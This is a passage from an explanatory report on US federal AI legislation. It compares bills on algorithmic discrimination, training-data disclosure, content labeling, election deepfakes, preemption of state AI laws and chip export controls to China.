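The company would do this "to the extent possible" and could explain why it was unable to complete a step. It would send the FTC a summary before first using the software and another every year, but would keep the full assessment. The public would see less than the FTC, in an online database listing each company, the decision its software makes, the data sources where possible, and how to appeal.

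This protects trade secrets but also makes a careless assessment hard to detect. The bill would require a company to try to reduce serious harm, but it doesn't ban discriminatory results, so a company could comply even if its attempt failed. The FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the rules, but the people affected could not sue under them.

The FTC would have two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years after that. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, companies might have no duties until January 2031.

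### The AI Civil Rights Act

Clarke and Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, have a stricter bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) would make it illegal to sell or use an algorithm that causes unjustified differences in how different groups fare in important decisions. It would apply to companies of any size and cover more decisions than Wyden's bill, including ones about policing, bail, immigration and voting. For government uses, though, it would mainly regulate the software's suppliers. In August 2026, Steptoe still listed the bill as only introduced.

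A company would have to assess whether an algorithm could plausibly cause harm before releasing or using it. If so, the company would have to hire an independent auditor to examine the design, the training data and the results for different groups. Companies that use the algorithm would repeat the assessment every year and hire an auditor if they found harm. The FTC would receive each full evaluation and later publish it, and the company would post a summary. The public versions could omit trade secrets, but the FTC's copy would have to include them.

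The first step is the weak point because a company that found no plausible harm would not need an auditor, though it would have to send the FTC its reasons. When an audit was required, the company would also choose and pay the auditor, who could have no other financial interest in the company.

The penalties would be much heavier than in most AI bills. A state could seek $15,000 per violation or 4 percent of a company's average annual revenue, whichever is greater. An individual could win triple damages or $15,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus punitive damages and legal fees. Companies could not use arbitration clauses to keep these cases out of court.

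### One hiring tool under both bills

Suppose a retailer with $80 million in annual receipts uses software to rank applicants for warehouse jobs. It bought the software from a vendor with $6 million in receipts. The software selects 300 of 600 men (50 percent) for interviews but only 120 of 400 women (30 percent), mostly because it marks down anyone with a gap in employment. The women's selection rate is therefore 60 percent of the men's. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 80 percent is a warning sign.

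Under the Algorithmic Accountability Act, both companies would have to look for this difference if they had data on applicants' sex. They would report it to the FTC in summary form, and the retailer would have to try to reduce it. The rejected women might never find out, because the public database would not have to include the test results.

Under the AI Civil Rights Act, the retailer would have to show that penalizing employment gaps was necessary for a substantial and legitimate purpose, such as finding reliable workers. The software would still break the law if another method, perhaps a short skills test, could serve that purpose with a smaller difference between men and women. If women had been offered interviews at the same rate as men, 80 more of them would have got one. If a court counted one violation per woman, the minimum award would total $1.2 million if all 80 sued, and a state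 could seek $3.2 million.

The women could already sue the retailer under employment law, which covers unintended discrimination, but they would first have to learn that the software had treated women differently. It is less clear whether they could sue the vendor. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant's case against the software company Workday proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of employers. The AI Civil Rights Act would make vendors directly responsible.

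### Why disparate impact divides the parties

The retailer in this example did not set out to reject women. Lawyers call an unjustified difference in results a disparate impact, and it can be illegal without intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court accepted this rule in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The company's diploma and test requirements were unnecessary for the jobs and excluded many Black workers. Congress wrote the rule into employment law in 1991.

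Democrats and civil rights groups want to extend disparate-impact liability, which doesn't require proof of intent, to algorithms because software has no intentions to prove. A model trained on past hiring decisions can pick up their biases through details such as ZIP codes, even if the data omits applicants' race. A law that prohibited only deliberate discrimination would not cover most of these cases.

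Many Republicans object that groups' results differ for many reasons besides bias, and that the easiest way for a company to avoid a lawsuit is to adjust its scores until the groups' results are equal. Doing so could mean treating individual applicants differently because of their race or sex, which is itself discrimination. President Trump made a similar argument in an April 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases a low priority.

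The AI Civil Rights Act partly addresses this objection by letting a company justify a difference, but the defense is narrow. The alternative method only has to be able to serve the company's purpose, and the text doesn't cover its cost. The bill also treats an algorithm as a single practice unless the company proves that the algorithm's parts can be separated. Under employment law, a plaintiff must normally identify the specific practice that caused the difference.

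The list of protected traits also makes agreement harder. It includes gender identity, immigration status, source of income and income level, so a landlord might have to legally defend using screening software whenever it turned down more poor applicants than rich ones. However, the bill lets companies consider whether someone can pay for the specific thing being offered.

Wyden's bill avoids the ban but has not attracted Republican support either, perhaps partly because a written record of unequal results would help people sue under existing laws. The parties were less divided in 2022, when a bipartisan House committee vote approved a privacy bill that contained a civil rights clause.

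### Who would disclose what

The disclosure bills have more support from both parties. They differ in who receives the information and in what happens to someone who withholds it:

| Bill | Who has the duty | What they disclose, and to whom | Main penalty | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Providers of widely used or very capable models | Training data, test results and limitations, to the FTC and the public | FTC penalties | Sent to House Energy and Commerce in March 2026 |
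| Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act | Creators of training datasets | Copyrighted works used, to the Copyright Office | At least $5,000 | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| CLEAR Act | Anyone who trains or releases a generative model | Registered works used, to the Copyright Office, which publishes the notice | At least $5,000 per failure, up to $2.5 million a year | Sent to Senate Judiciary in February 2026 |
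| TRAIN Act | Developers that receive a subpoena | A copyright owner's works, to that owner | A court presumes that the developer copied the work | Introduced in both chambers |
| AI Labeling Act | AI providers and online platforms | Labels, to viewers and listeners | FTC penalties, plus up to $25,000 for tampering | Sent to Senate Commerce in June 2026 |
| COPIED Act | Makers of AI and editing tools | Data on a file's origin, if the user chooses to attach it | FTC penalties and damages | Sent to Senate Commerce in April 2025 |
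| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | People who distribute deceptive election media | Nothing, because the bill is a ban | Lawsuits by the candidate shown, in the 2023 version | Introduced in both chambers |

### Training data

The broadest of these bills comes from Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler (R-New York) and Sara Jacobs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would apply to any model that has more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, was trained with more than 10^26 operations, or could pose a significant risk to security, health or civil rights. The model's provider would have to summarize where the training data came from and report how the model performed in tests on subjects such as medicine, elections and hiring. Jacobs's office (2026) argued that people generally can't get this information now, even though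 biased models can affect decisions on loans and housing.

Companies could leave out details that would endanger security or that another federal law required them to withhold. The bill has no express exception for trade secrets, which developers often cite as a reason not to describe their data, but it asks only for a "broad description" of the data rather than the data itself. "Fully open-source" models would be exempt, but the bill doesn't define the term. A company that published a model's weights and kept its training data secret would probably claim the exemption, and the FTC would have to decide whether it qualified.

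Other members want more specific information for writers, artists and musicians. Adam Schiff introduced the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act in April 2024, when he was in the House. It would have required a notice to the Copyright Office, before a generative model's release, summarizing the copyrighted works in its training data. Schiff, now a senator, and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, have revived the idea in the Senate's *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (2026), known as the CLEAR Act.

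A developer would have to file the notice at least 30 days before it released a model or used it commercially, even if only inside the company. Models already in use would need a notice too. If a developer didn't file one, the owner of a work could sue but would recover only legal costs, and the civil penalty would go to the Copyright Office. A court could also order the developer to stop using the work until it filed.

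Compliance could be very difficult. A training dataset may contain billions of web pages, and a page usually doesn't show whether someone has registered its text with the Copyright Office. The bill has no exception for small developers, so a student who gave away a small model would also need to file. A large company would reach the $2.5 million annual cap after 500 violations at the minimum penalty, and paying that might cost it less than checking its data. The bill may therefore be hardest on the developers least able to pay, although Senator Schiff's office (2026) quoted Curtis as saying that it balances innovation with transparency.

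The TRAIN Act avoids much of that cost by waiting for a copyright owner to ask. Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, based it on an existing procedure for identifying people who pirate works online, according to Senator Welch's office's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025). Under the U.S. Senate's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), the process would work as follows:

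1. The owner swears to a good-faith belief that a developer trained a model on the owner's work, and gives a federal court clerk a proposed subpoena.
2. The clerk signs it if the paperwork is in order. No judge has to weigh the evidence.
3. The developer must promptly hand over copies of the owner's works from its training material, or records that identify them.
4. If the developer refuses, a court will presume that it copied the work, unless the developer proves otherwise.

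The presumption would not settle a copyright case, because the developer could still argue that its copying was fair use, which needs no permission. In June 2025, a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could train models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. How a developer got a work can therefore matter as much as whether it used it, but neither the CLEAR Act nor the TRAIN Act expressly requires developers to disclose how they got the works they used.

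Mondaq's *New House Bill on AI Transparency Aims to Pull Back the Curtain* notes possible objections about administrative burden and trade secrets. The TRAIN Act limits the risk to trade secrets, since copyright owners could see only records about their own works and would have to keep them confidential. Courts could also punish requests made in bad faith. But thousands of requests made in good faith could be expensive to answer, particularly for a small developer with no searchable index of its data.

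### Labels and records of origin

Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, first introduced a labeling bill with John Kennedy in 2023. "If any content is made by artificial intelligence, it should be labeled," he said in Axios' *Schatz, Kennedy roll out AI labeling bill* (2023). In June 2026, he introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026) with Curtis and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. It would require labels on AI-generated audio, video and images but not yet on text, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images*.

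The U.S. Senate text would require two labels on each file, one that people could see or hear and one that software could read. The software-readable label would record the AI system, its version, and the date and time, but would not have to identify the user. Platforms would have to show viewers that a file carried such a label and could not remove it. They would also have to try to counter the "liar's dividend", the advantage a dishonest person gains by dismissing a real recording as fake. A separate rule would require chatbots to identify themselves as AI.

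The U.S. Senate's *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2025), or COPIED Act, from Cantwell, Blackburn and Heinrich, would let users decide whether to label their content. Toolmakers would have two years to offer a way to attach provenance information, a machine-readable record of a file's origin and history. Artists could also attach this record to their own work, and anyone who wanted to knowingly train a commercial AI system on that work would then need the owner's consent.

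A photographer could therefore demand payment without first winning an argument about fair use. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, objected to an earlier version in 2024, warning that developers could face more lawsuits and lose access to data they need. The effect would depend on how many people attached the records. If cameras and editing programs attached them automatically, developers could need a license to use much of the new material on the web.

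### Do labels survive, and do people believe them?

Screenshots don't preserve provenance information, and platforms often remove it when they process an upload. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video containing this information to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told users that the video was not real. The AI Labeling Act's rules for platforms address this failure.

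A watermark is harder to lose because it is a hidden pattern in the image or sound itself. Many watermarks survive ordinary compression and cropping, but a determined person can often remove them. *UnMarker* (2025), by Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo, describes an attack that can be carried out without knowing how a particular watermark works. It cut the detection rate of the most resistant watermark they tested to 43 percent.

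A watermark law would therefore work better against careless users than against professional propagandists, who could also run an open-weight model with the watermarking switched off. The AI Labeling Act would ban products meant mainly for removing labels, but sellers abroad might ignore the ban. If most AI images carried labels, people might trust an unlabeled fake more than they do now.

Labels that stay attached to content have mixed effects. In a study published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labeled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments on public policy. The arguments changed opinions by about ten percentage points on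 average, and telling readers that AI had written them made no significant difference.

Both experiments used text, so they are weak evidence about labels on realistic videos. They suggest that a label saying only "made with AI" is a poor guide to whether something is true. It can make people doubt accurate material without making arguments less persuasive.

### Election deepfakes and free speech

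The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, from Senator Klobuchar and Representative Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, would prohibit people from distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio or video of federal candidates in order to influence an election or raise money, according to Steptoe. An earlier version was one of three election bills that the Senate Rules Committee approved in May 2024. That version made exceptions for satire and news coverage, and would have let the candidate sue for damages or a court order to stop the distribution.

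A ban on deceptive political speech faces a serious First Amendment problem, because courts protect most political speech, even some that is false. A federal judge struck down a California law against election deepfakes in August 2025. Supporters of the federal bill can argue that forging a candidate's voice is closer to fraud than to opinion, and that a correction may come too late if a fake appears the day before an election. But a judge would have to separate deception from parody within hours.

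Representative Joseph Morelle, a New York Democrat, proposed a milder rule in July 2026. His AI Transparency in Elections Act would require a disclosure on political communications with substantially AI-generated images, audio or video, and impose a civil penalty for omitting it. Courts usually accept short factual disclosures more readily than bans, but the California judge had earlier noted that the state's required label would fill the whole screen of one parody video. The AI Labeling Act could have the same problem, since its visible label would apply to a satirical cartoon as much as to a forged speech. However, it would let the FTC make exceptions and would forbid courts to block protected speech in advance when they punish tampering with labels.

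## Should one federal standard replace state AI laws?

In 2025 Congress twice considered blocking state AI laws while putting almost no federal rules in their place, and both attempts failed. Later proposals have mostly been narrower, and the three frontier bills of late 2026 would let states keep stronger laws. The argument for one standard is weakest for the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, because those laws are already similar. It is stronger for laws on chatbots and automated decisions, which differ more from state to state.

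### The light-touch position

Light-touch regulation means adding few new duties for AI companies until existing law proves unable to deal with a particular harm. Its supporters think sector regulators, such as the FDA and bank regulators, can handle most problems. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards rather than create a new body to write AI rules. Speaker Mike Johnson went further in September 2026, telling reporters that AI companies "can self-regulate", Roll Call reported.

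Supporters also argue that early rules keep new companies out of the market. A start-up has to pay lawyers before it has much revenue, and it may not know which rules apply to its product. The chip designer Arm made a similar point about uncertainty in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework*.

In 2022 the economist Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found that Europe's privacy law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's store, and that the arrival of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been misusing people's data. The law set a single standard for the whole European Union, so the study is evidence of the burden of demanding rules, not of rules that differ from place to place.

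Critics of differing state rules argue that AI is a national market. A developer usually offers the same model in every state, so the strictest state can end up setting the rule for people who never voted for its legislature. "AI doesn't understand state borders," Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025). This is a good reason for one federal rule, but it doesn't settle how strict that rule should be, because a demanding standard would also end the differences between states.

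### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025 as the first bill in his light-touch AI framework. It would let companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal rules that hinder an AI product. Regulators call such a program a sandbox. Britain started one for financial technology in 2016, and Arizona, Wyoming and Utah later set up their own, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*.

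The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would let a company of any size ask a federal agency to waive or modify the agency's regulations and guidance, including regulations that a statute requires the agency to issue. The company would need to have a US business or plan to set one up. The program could not waive a statute itself or a state law.

Suppose a company wants to sell an AI tool that reads X-rays, and an FDA regulation prevents it. The application would go through these steps:

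1. The company applies to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It identifies the regulation, explains the product's benefits and describes how it would limit the risks.
2. The office sends the application to the FDA within 14 days. The FDA then has 90 days to decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and can ask for 30 more.
3. If the FDA misses the deadline, the office presumes that it has no objection.
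4. If the FDA refuses, the company can appeal to the director of the White House office, who has 60 days to decide and can overrule the FDA.
5. The company signs an agreement on how it will limit the risks. It must report harmful incidents within 72 hours.

A waiver would last two years. The company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years, and the director would have to approve each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken the agreement. The whole program would end after 12 years. The director could also propose waivers without a company's request, and any company could then apply to use them.

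Patients would keep their rights to sue for actual damages, and the company would have to disclose that it was operating under a waiver. But as long as the company kept to the agreement, the FDA could not punish it for breaking the waived rule.

Each year the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them. Members could introduce a joint resolution to make those changes, and the resolution would need the president's signature. The House would vote after two hours of debate. In the Senate, opponents could not filibuster the motion to begin debate, but the bill sets no limit on the debate that follows, so they might still be able to block the resolution itself.

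The Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development* argues that waiving a rule for one product is politically easier than rewriting it for a whole industry. A waiver could also produce evidence about whether the rule is necessary, but that evidence could be misleading because the companies that win waivers may be the most careful ones.

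The National Consumer Law Center joined a letter opposing waivers that could last a decade. Another weakness is that a White House official whose mission is to promote AI could overrule the agency that knows the product best. The bill also defines economic damage as physical harm to property, so savings a customer lost by following a chatbot's bad advice would count as a risk only if the company had acted unfairly or deceptively.

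The SANDBOX Act would do little for frontier developers, since few federal regulations restrict how they train or release models. These developers complain mainly about state laws, which Cruz had tried to suspend earlier that summer.

### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House passed its budget bill by 215 to 214, IAPP reported. One provision would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to DLA Piper. It exempted laws that carry criminal penalties and laws that make it easier to use AI. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, states could still have passed new AI laws but would have had little reason to pass ones they couldn't enforce.

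The House provision would have set no federal rules to replace the state laws it blocked. Until 2035, for example, employers could have ignored a state law requiring them to test their hiring software for bias.

Republicans chose a budget bill to avoid a filibuster, but a plain ban on enforcing state laws might not have counted as taxing or spending, as the budget process requires. Cruz therefore made the ban a condition of receiving money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. A state could have kept its AI laws by giving up the money.

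This solved the procedural problem but created a political one, because rural states wanted the money. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators also thought their own states had good AI laws. Cruz shortened the moratorium to five years and applied it only to states that wanted part of a new $500 million fund, according to The Markup (2025).

Marsha Blackburn agreed to a version with exceptions for some state laws, such as those protecting children, but critics told PBS that it could still have blocked those laws if they put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Companies could have argued, for example, that a law requiring them to redesign a chatbot for children imposed such a burden.

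Blackburn withdrew her support on 30 June. According to MeriTalk, she said Congress could not block state protections until it had passed its own protections for children's safety and privacy. Early the next morning the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn and Maria Cantwell that removed the moratorium. Thom Tillis cast the only vote to keep it.

The margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision, and once his deal with Blackburn had collapsed, other supporters had little to gain by voting to keep a provision that would fail anyway. But the opposition was bipartisan. Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators had lobbied against the moratorium, and Arkansas's Republican governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, celebrated the vote.

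### The defense bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill. A draft executive order against state AI laws leaked on 20 November 2025, and the White House seemed to hold it back while Congress made the attempt, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). The attempt failed after objections from both parties, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Negotiators released the final defense bill without preemption in early December, and President Trump signed his order on 11 December.

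The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the order's text. It tells several parts of the government to act against state laws:

- The attorney general must create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. The task force can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful.
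- The Commerce Secretary must publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. States on the list lose access to broadband money that is left over after they have paid for building networks, as far as federal law allows.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The FTC must explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.

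The order has exceptions for child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI, but they apply only to the legislation that the White House would recommend to Congress. The order doesn't stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law. Tech Policy Press reported that Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, promised the administration would leave such laws alone, but his promise doesn't bind the task force.

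An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The administration needs either a court ruling that the law conflicts with the Constitution or federal law, or an agency that Congress has authorized to override state laws. It is also difficult to argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce, because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold in the state, although most of those farmers were elsewhere.

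The administration's pressure can affect state AI laws without a court ruling, as Colorado shows. The state's 2024 law required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies on notifying the public on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure, but they were not the only cause, since Colorado had already postponed the law in 2025.

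On 1 July, the FTC proposed a policy statement that used Colorado's law as its main example, although the state had already repealed it (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). Under the statement, companies that "alter or steer" a model's answers to comply with a state law could be deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. A company could then face a state penalty for leaving its model unchanged or a federal one for changing it. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law.

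### The proposals of 2026

On 20 March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress bar states from regulating AI development, from unduly burdening the use of AI for things that would be legal without it, and from penalizing developers when other people misuse their models. States could still enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. They could also decide where companies may build data centers and how their own agencies use AI.

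The administration proposed some federal duties in return, mainly to protect children. AI services that minors are likely to use would need age checks and features to reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. For frontier models, the administration asked only that national security agencies have enough expertise to understand them and plan for the dangers. Developers would have no new duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident. *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation* (Kraus, 2026) reported that Johnson and other influential Republicans supported the plan, but it was not attached to any bill.

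Blackburn had published her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, two days earlier. The name is short for *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act*. The draft is mostly a collection of other bills. It includes the GUARD Act's chatbot rules, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing program, product liability for AI systems and the TRAIN Act's subpoenas. It would also repeal Section 230, require chatbot developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm, and require large employers to report quarterly on AI's effects on jobs.

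Despite its title, the draft would leave many state laws in place. Its general clause preserves "any generally applicable law", including common law and rules for particular industries, even when it deals with AI. The parts on children's safety and product liability have their own clauses on state law.

Blackburn said in 2025 that national protections should come before preemption, and her draft contains far more such protections than the White House plan. Her draft would declare that training AI on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use, while the White House wants Congress to leave that question to the courts. The White House also opposes "open-ended liability" in rules on children, whereas Blackburn would give people more ways to sue.

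Senators Thune and Klobuchar have been working on a third approach. Their bill in the previous Congress would have required reports from companies that use AI for important decisions such as lending, and would have let developers of the highest-risk systems certify their own compliance with federal standards. The text of its successor was still secret in September 2026, so its effect on state laws is unknown. Roll Call reported that Cruz was helping to write it but that Cantwell was not part of the talks. Thune called it the "right approach" but was unsure whether it would gain any support.

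### What each clause would do to New York's law

The proposals would treat New York's RAISE Act, with its required safety frameworks and 72-hour deadline for incident reports, very differently:

| Proposal | State rules it would displace | Kind of clause | Effect on the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all AI rules | Ten-year pause with no federal rule | New York could not enforce it |
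| Senate version, June 2025 | Nearly all AI rules, in states that take the money | Conditional pause with no federal rule | New York could enforce it by giving up the money |
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | Rules on development, and some on use and misuse | Ceiling, with few federal duties for frontier developers | Displaced, with no similar federal duty |
| Blackburn draft, March 2026 | Unclear, but not general laws | Mixed | Probably survives, because companies could obey both |
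| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Rules on development | Three-year ceiling | Displaced, and the deadline becomes 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules on catastrophic risk | Ceiling with no end date | Mostly displaced, but the federal deadline is also 72 hours |
| Frontier bills of late 2026 | Weaker rules on the same subjects | Floor | Stronger parts survive |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill | Unpublished | Unknown | Unknown |

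The table omits the December 2025 order because the order does not directly displace any state law. The RAISE Act, for example, stays in force unless a court blocks it.

The limits of clauses that cover only "development" are hard to draw, even though such clauses look narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares two kinds of chatbot law. A law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive the Great American AI Act. A law that required changes to a model's training or testing before release might not, even if both laws were meant to protect children.

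The June draft would also have overridden state laws on subjects other than catastrophic risk. Roll Call reported that a document from Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, along with part of another on watermarks. Congress has not passed a training-data rule to replace the first law.

### How much of a burden are differing state laws?

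Supporters of preemption often cite the number of state bills. In May 2025, about 1,000 AI bills were pending or law in states and cities, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. Every state considered AI legislation that year, and 38 adopted about 100 measures, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited in ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*.

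These counts are a poor measure of the cost to companies, because most bills never pass and many that do place no requirements on developers. The 2025 measures included a North Dakota law against using AI-powered robots to stalk people and a New York law about state agencies' own software. A better measure would be the extra amount a company spends to comply with several states' laws instead of one, but the argument in Congress has rested mostly on bill counts and companies' own statements.

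The Future of Privacy Forum found that the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois define frontier models and catastrophic risk in much the same way and require similar frameworks and reports. The differences are limited. California allows 15 days for most incident reports, while the other two allow 72 hours. New York and Illinois also require companies to file information about their owners, and allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with California's $1 million. A developer that reported incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when someone was in immediate danger, would meet the deadlines in all three states.

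Most of these duties also apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which weakens the argument about start-ups. A small company that sells hiring software in 20 states has a stronger complaint, because it could face different definitions of discrimination, different notices and different audit rules, with far less money to spend on lawyers.

California's data breach law, which requires companies to tell people when their data is stolen, took effect in 2003. By 2018 every state had such a law, with different deadlines and definitions. Companies have complained about the differences for two decades but still do business nationwide. This suggests that a patchwork of state laws is tolerable when a company can follow the strictest rule everywhere. It would be much worse if one state required something that another prohibited, but a federal law limited to such direct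 conflicts could fix that without displacing other state laws.

Most preemption proposals would also leave a large source of differences between states in place, because they would preserve general consumer protection laws. Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* that eight state attorneys general used such laws to sue OpenAI separately in their own courts on 14 October 2026, alleging that it had misleadingly marketed ChatGPT as safe. Those courts could reach different conclusions about what OpenAI owed its users even if Congress had displaced every state law written specifically for AI.

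### Why the newest frontier bills keep stronger state laws

State frontier laws were only proposals when the House voted for its moratorium. By the time Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in November 2026, California's law had been in force for almost a year and New York's was weeks from taking effect. A federal ceiling would now take away protections that people already have. Under the SAFE AI Act, most federal rules would not begin for 18 months, so a ceiling that took effect immediately could leave a long period with no rules.

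Preemption had made the Obernolte–Trahan proposal unpopular with some Democrats and safety advocates. Democrats won both chambers in November, so they no longer need to accept a federal ceiling on state rules to get a bill through committee. Some Republicans, including Celeste Maloy, the Utah sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, also want to protect their own states' laws. But a federal floor, which would let states set stricter rules, gives companies and Republicans who favor light regulation much less reason to support a bill, and a contested bill would still need Republican votes in the Senate.

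A federal minimum that states may exceed could reduce the differences between state laws, but companies would still not have a single set of rules. If the minimum were as strict as New York's law, most states would have little reason to write their own, but states would keep adding to a weak one.

Someone would also have to decide which state laws count as stronger. Broadband Breakfast reported that Trahan's outline would keep state laws that are "more protective" than the federal bill. A shorter reporting deadline would clearly qualify. A state requirement to publish full test results that federal law let developers redact for security would be harder to classify, because it would give the public more information but might also help attackers. Unless the bill defined the term or gave the decision to a regulator, companies and states would have to settle such cases in court.

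## How has competition with China shaped AI bills?

Members of Congress cite competition with China both for and against regulating AI. Opponents of safety rules argue that slowing American companies would give China the lead. Others want to protect the American lead by keeping advanced chips out of China, and their bills have advanced further than bills on domestic AI safety. By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip bills in the annual defense bill, though neither chamber had voted on the final text.

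### Would regulation cost the United States its lead?

Speaker Mike Johnson argued against regulation in September 2026, after people in the AI industry had warned of catastrophic risks. He told reporters that a moratorium on AI development would mean that "we will lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call.

The strength of this argument depends on how long a bill would delay American developers. The American lead may already be short, at least in hacking. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited an American developer's report that a free Chinese model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

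If the US lead is five months and Congress requires a 30-day review before each release, the best American models on the market would be about four months ahead. The loss would not grow with each new model, because a developer can train the next one while officials test the last. A ban on building data centers, by contrast, would shrink the lead more the longer it lasted. Johnson's argument is therefore good against the Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez moratorium but weak against incident reports and audits, which would cause little delay.

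Competition with China also supports some kinds of regulation. Several frontier bills would require developers to protect their model weights, partly because a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the models. Those requirements would not prevent copying that doesn't need the weights. The House Homeland Security Committee said federal investigations had found Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and reproduce the models' abilities. Senator Budd cited the rivalry to argue for more testing when he asked the White House to let CAISI publish its assessments again.

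### How the chip bills would work

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, and Nvidia designs most of the best ones. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department require a license to export them. In December 2025 President Trump approved sales to China of the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line. The next month the department made licenses for chips of that class easier to get, according to Lawfare. Several of the bills would limit the administration's freedom to make such decisions.

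| Bill | What it would do | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first choice of advanced chips | Passed the Senate in its fiscal 2026 defense bill, then dropped |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban some chip sales to China and let Congress review others | Approved by House Foreign Affairs in January 2026; due to join the fiscal 2027 defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require checks on where exported chips are | Approved 42–0 by House Foreign Affairs in March 2026; due to join the defense bill |
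| MATCH Act | Restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China | Approved by House Foreign Affairs in 2026; due to join the defense bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let officials control the renting of chips over the internet | Passed the House 369–22 in January 2026, but not the Senate |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Keep Chinese models out of federal agencies | Introduced in June 2025; not enacted |
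| Hawley's decoupling bill | Cut most AI ties with China | Introduced in January 2025; not enacted |

The GAIN AI Act, from Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have required companies to fill American orders for chips before seeking licenses to sell them to China. A company with 100,000 chips and American orders for 80,000 could have sought licenses for only the remaining 20,000. The bill would have had the most effect during a shortage and very little once supply caught up with demand.

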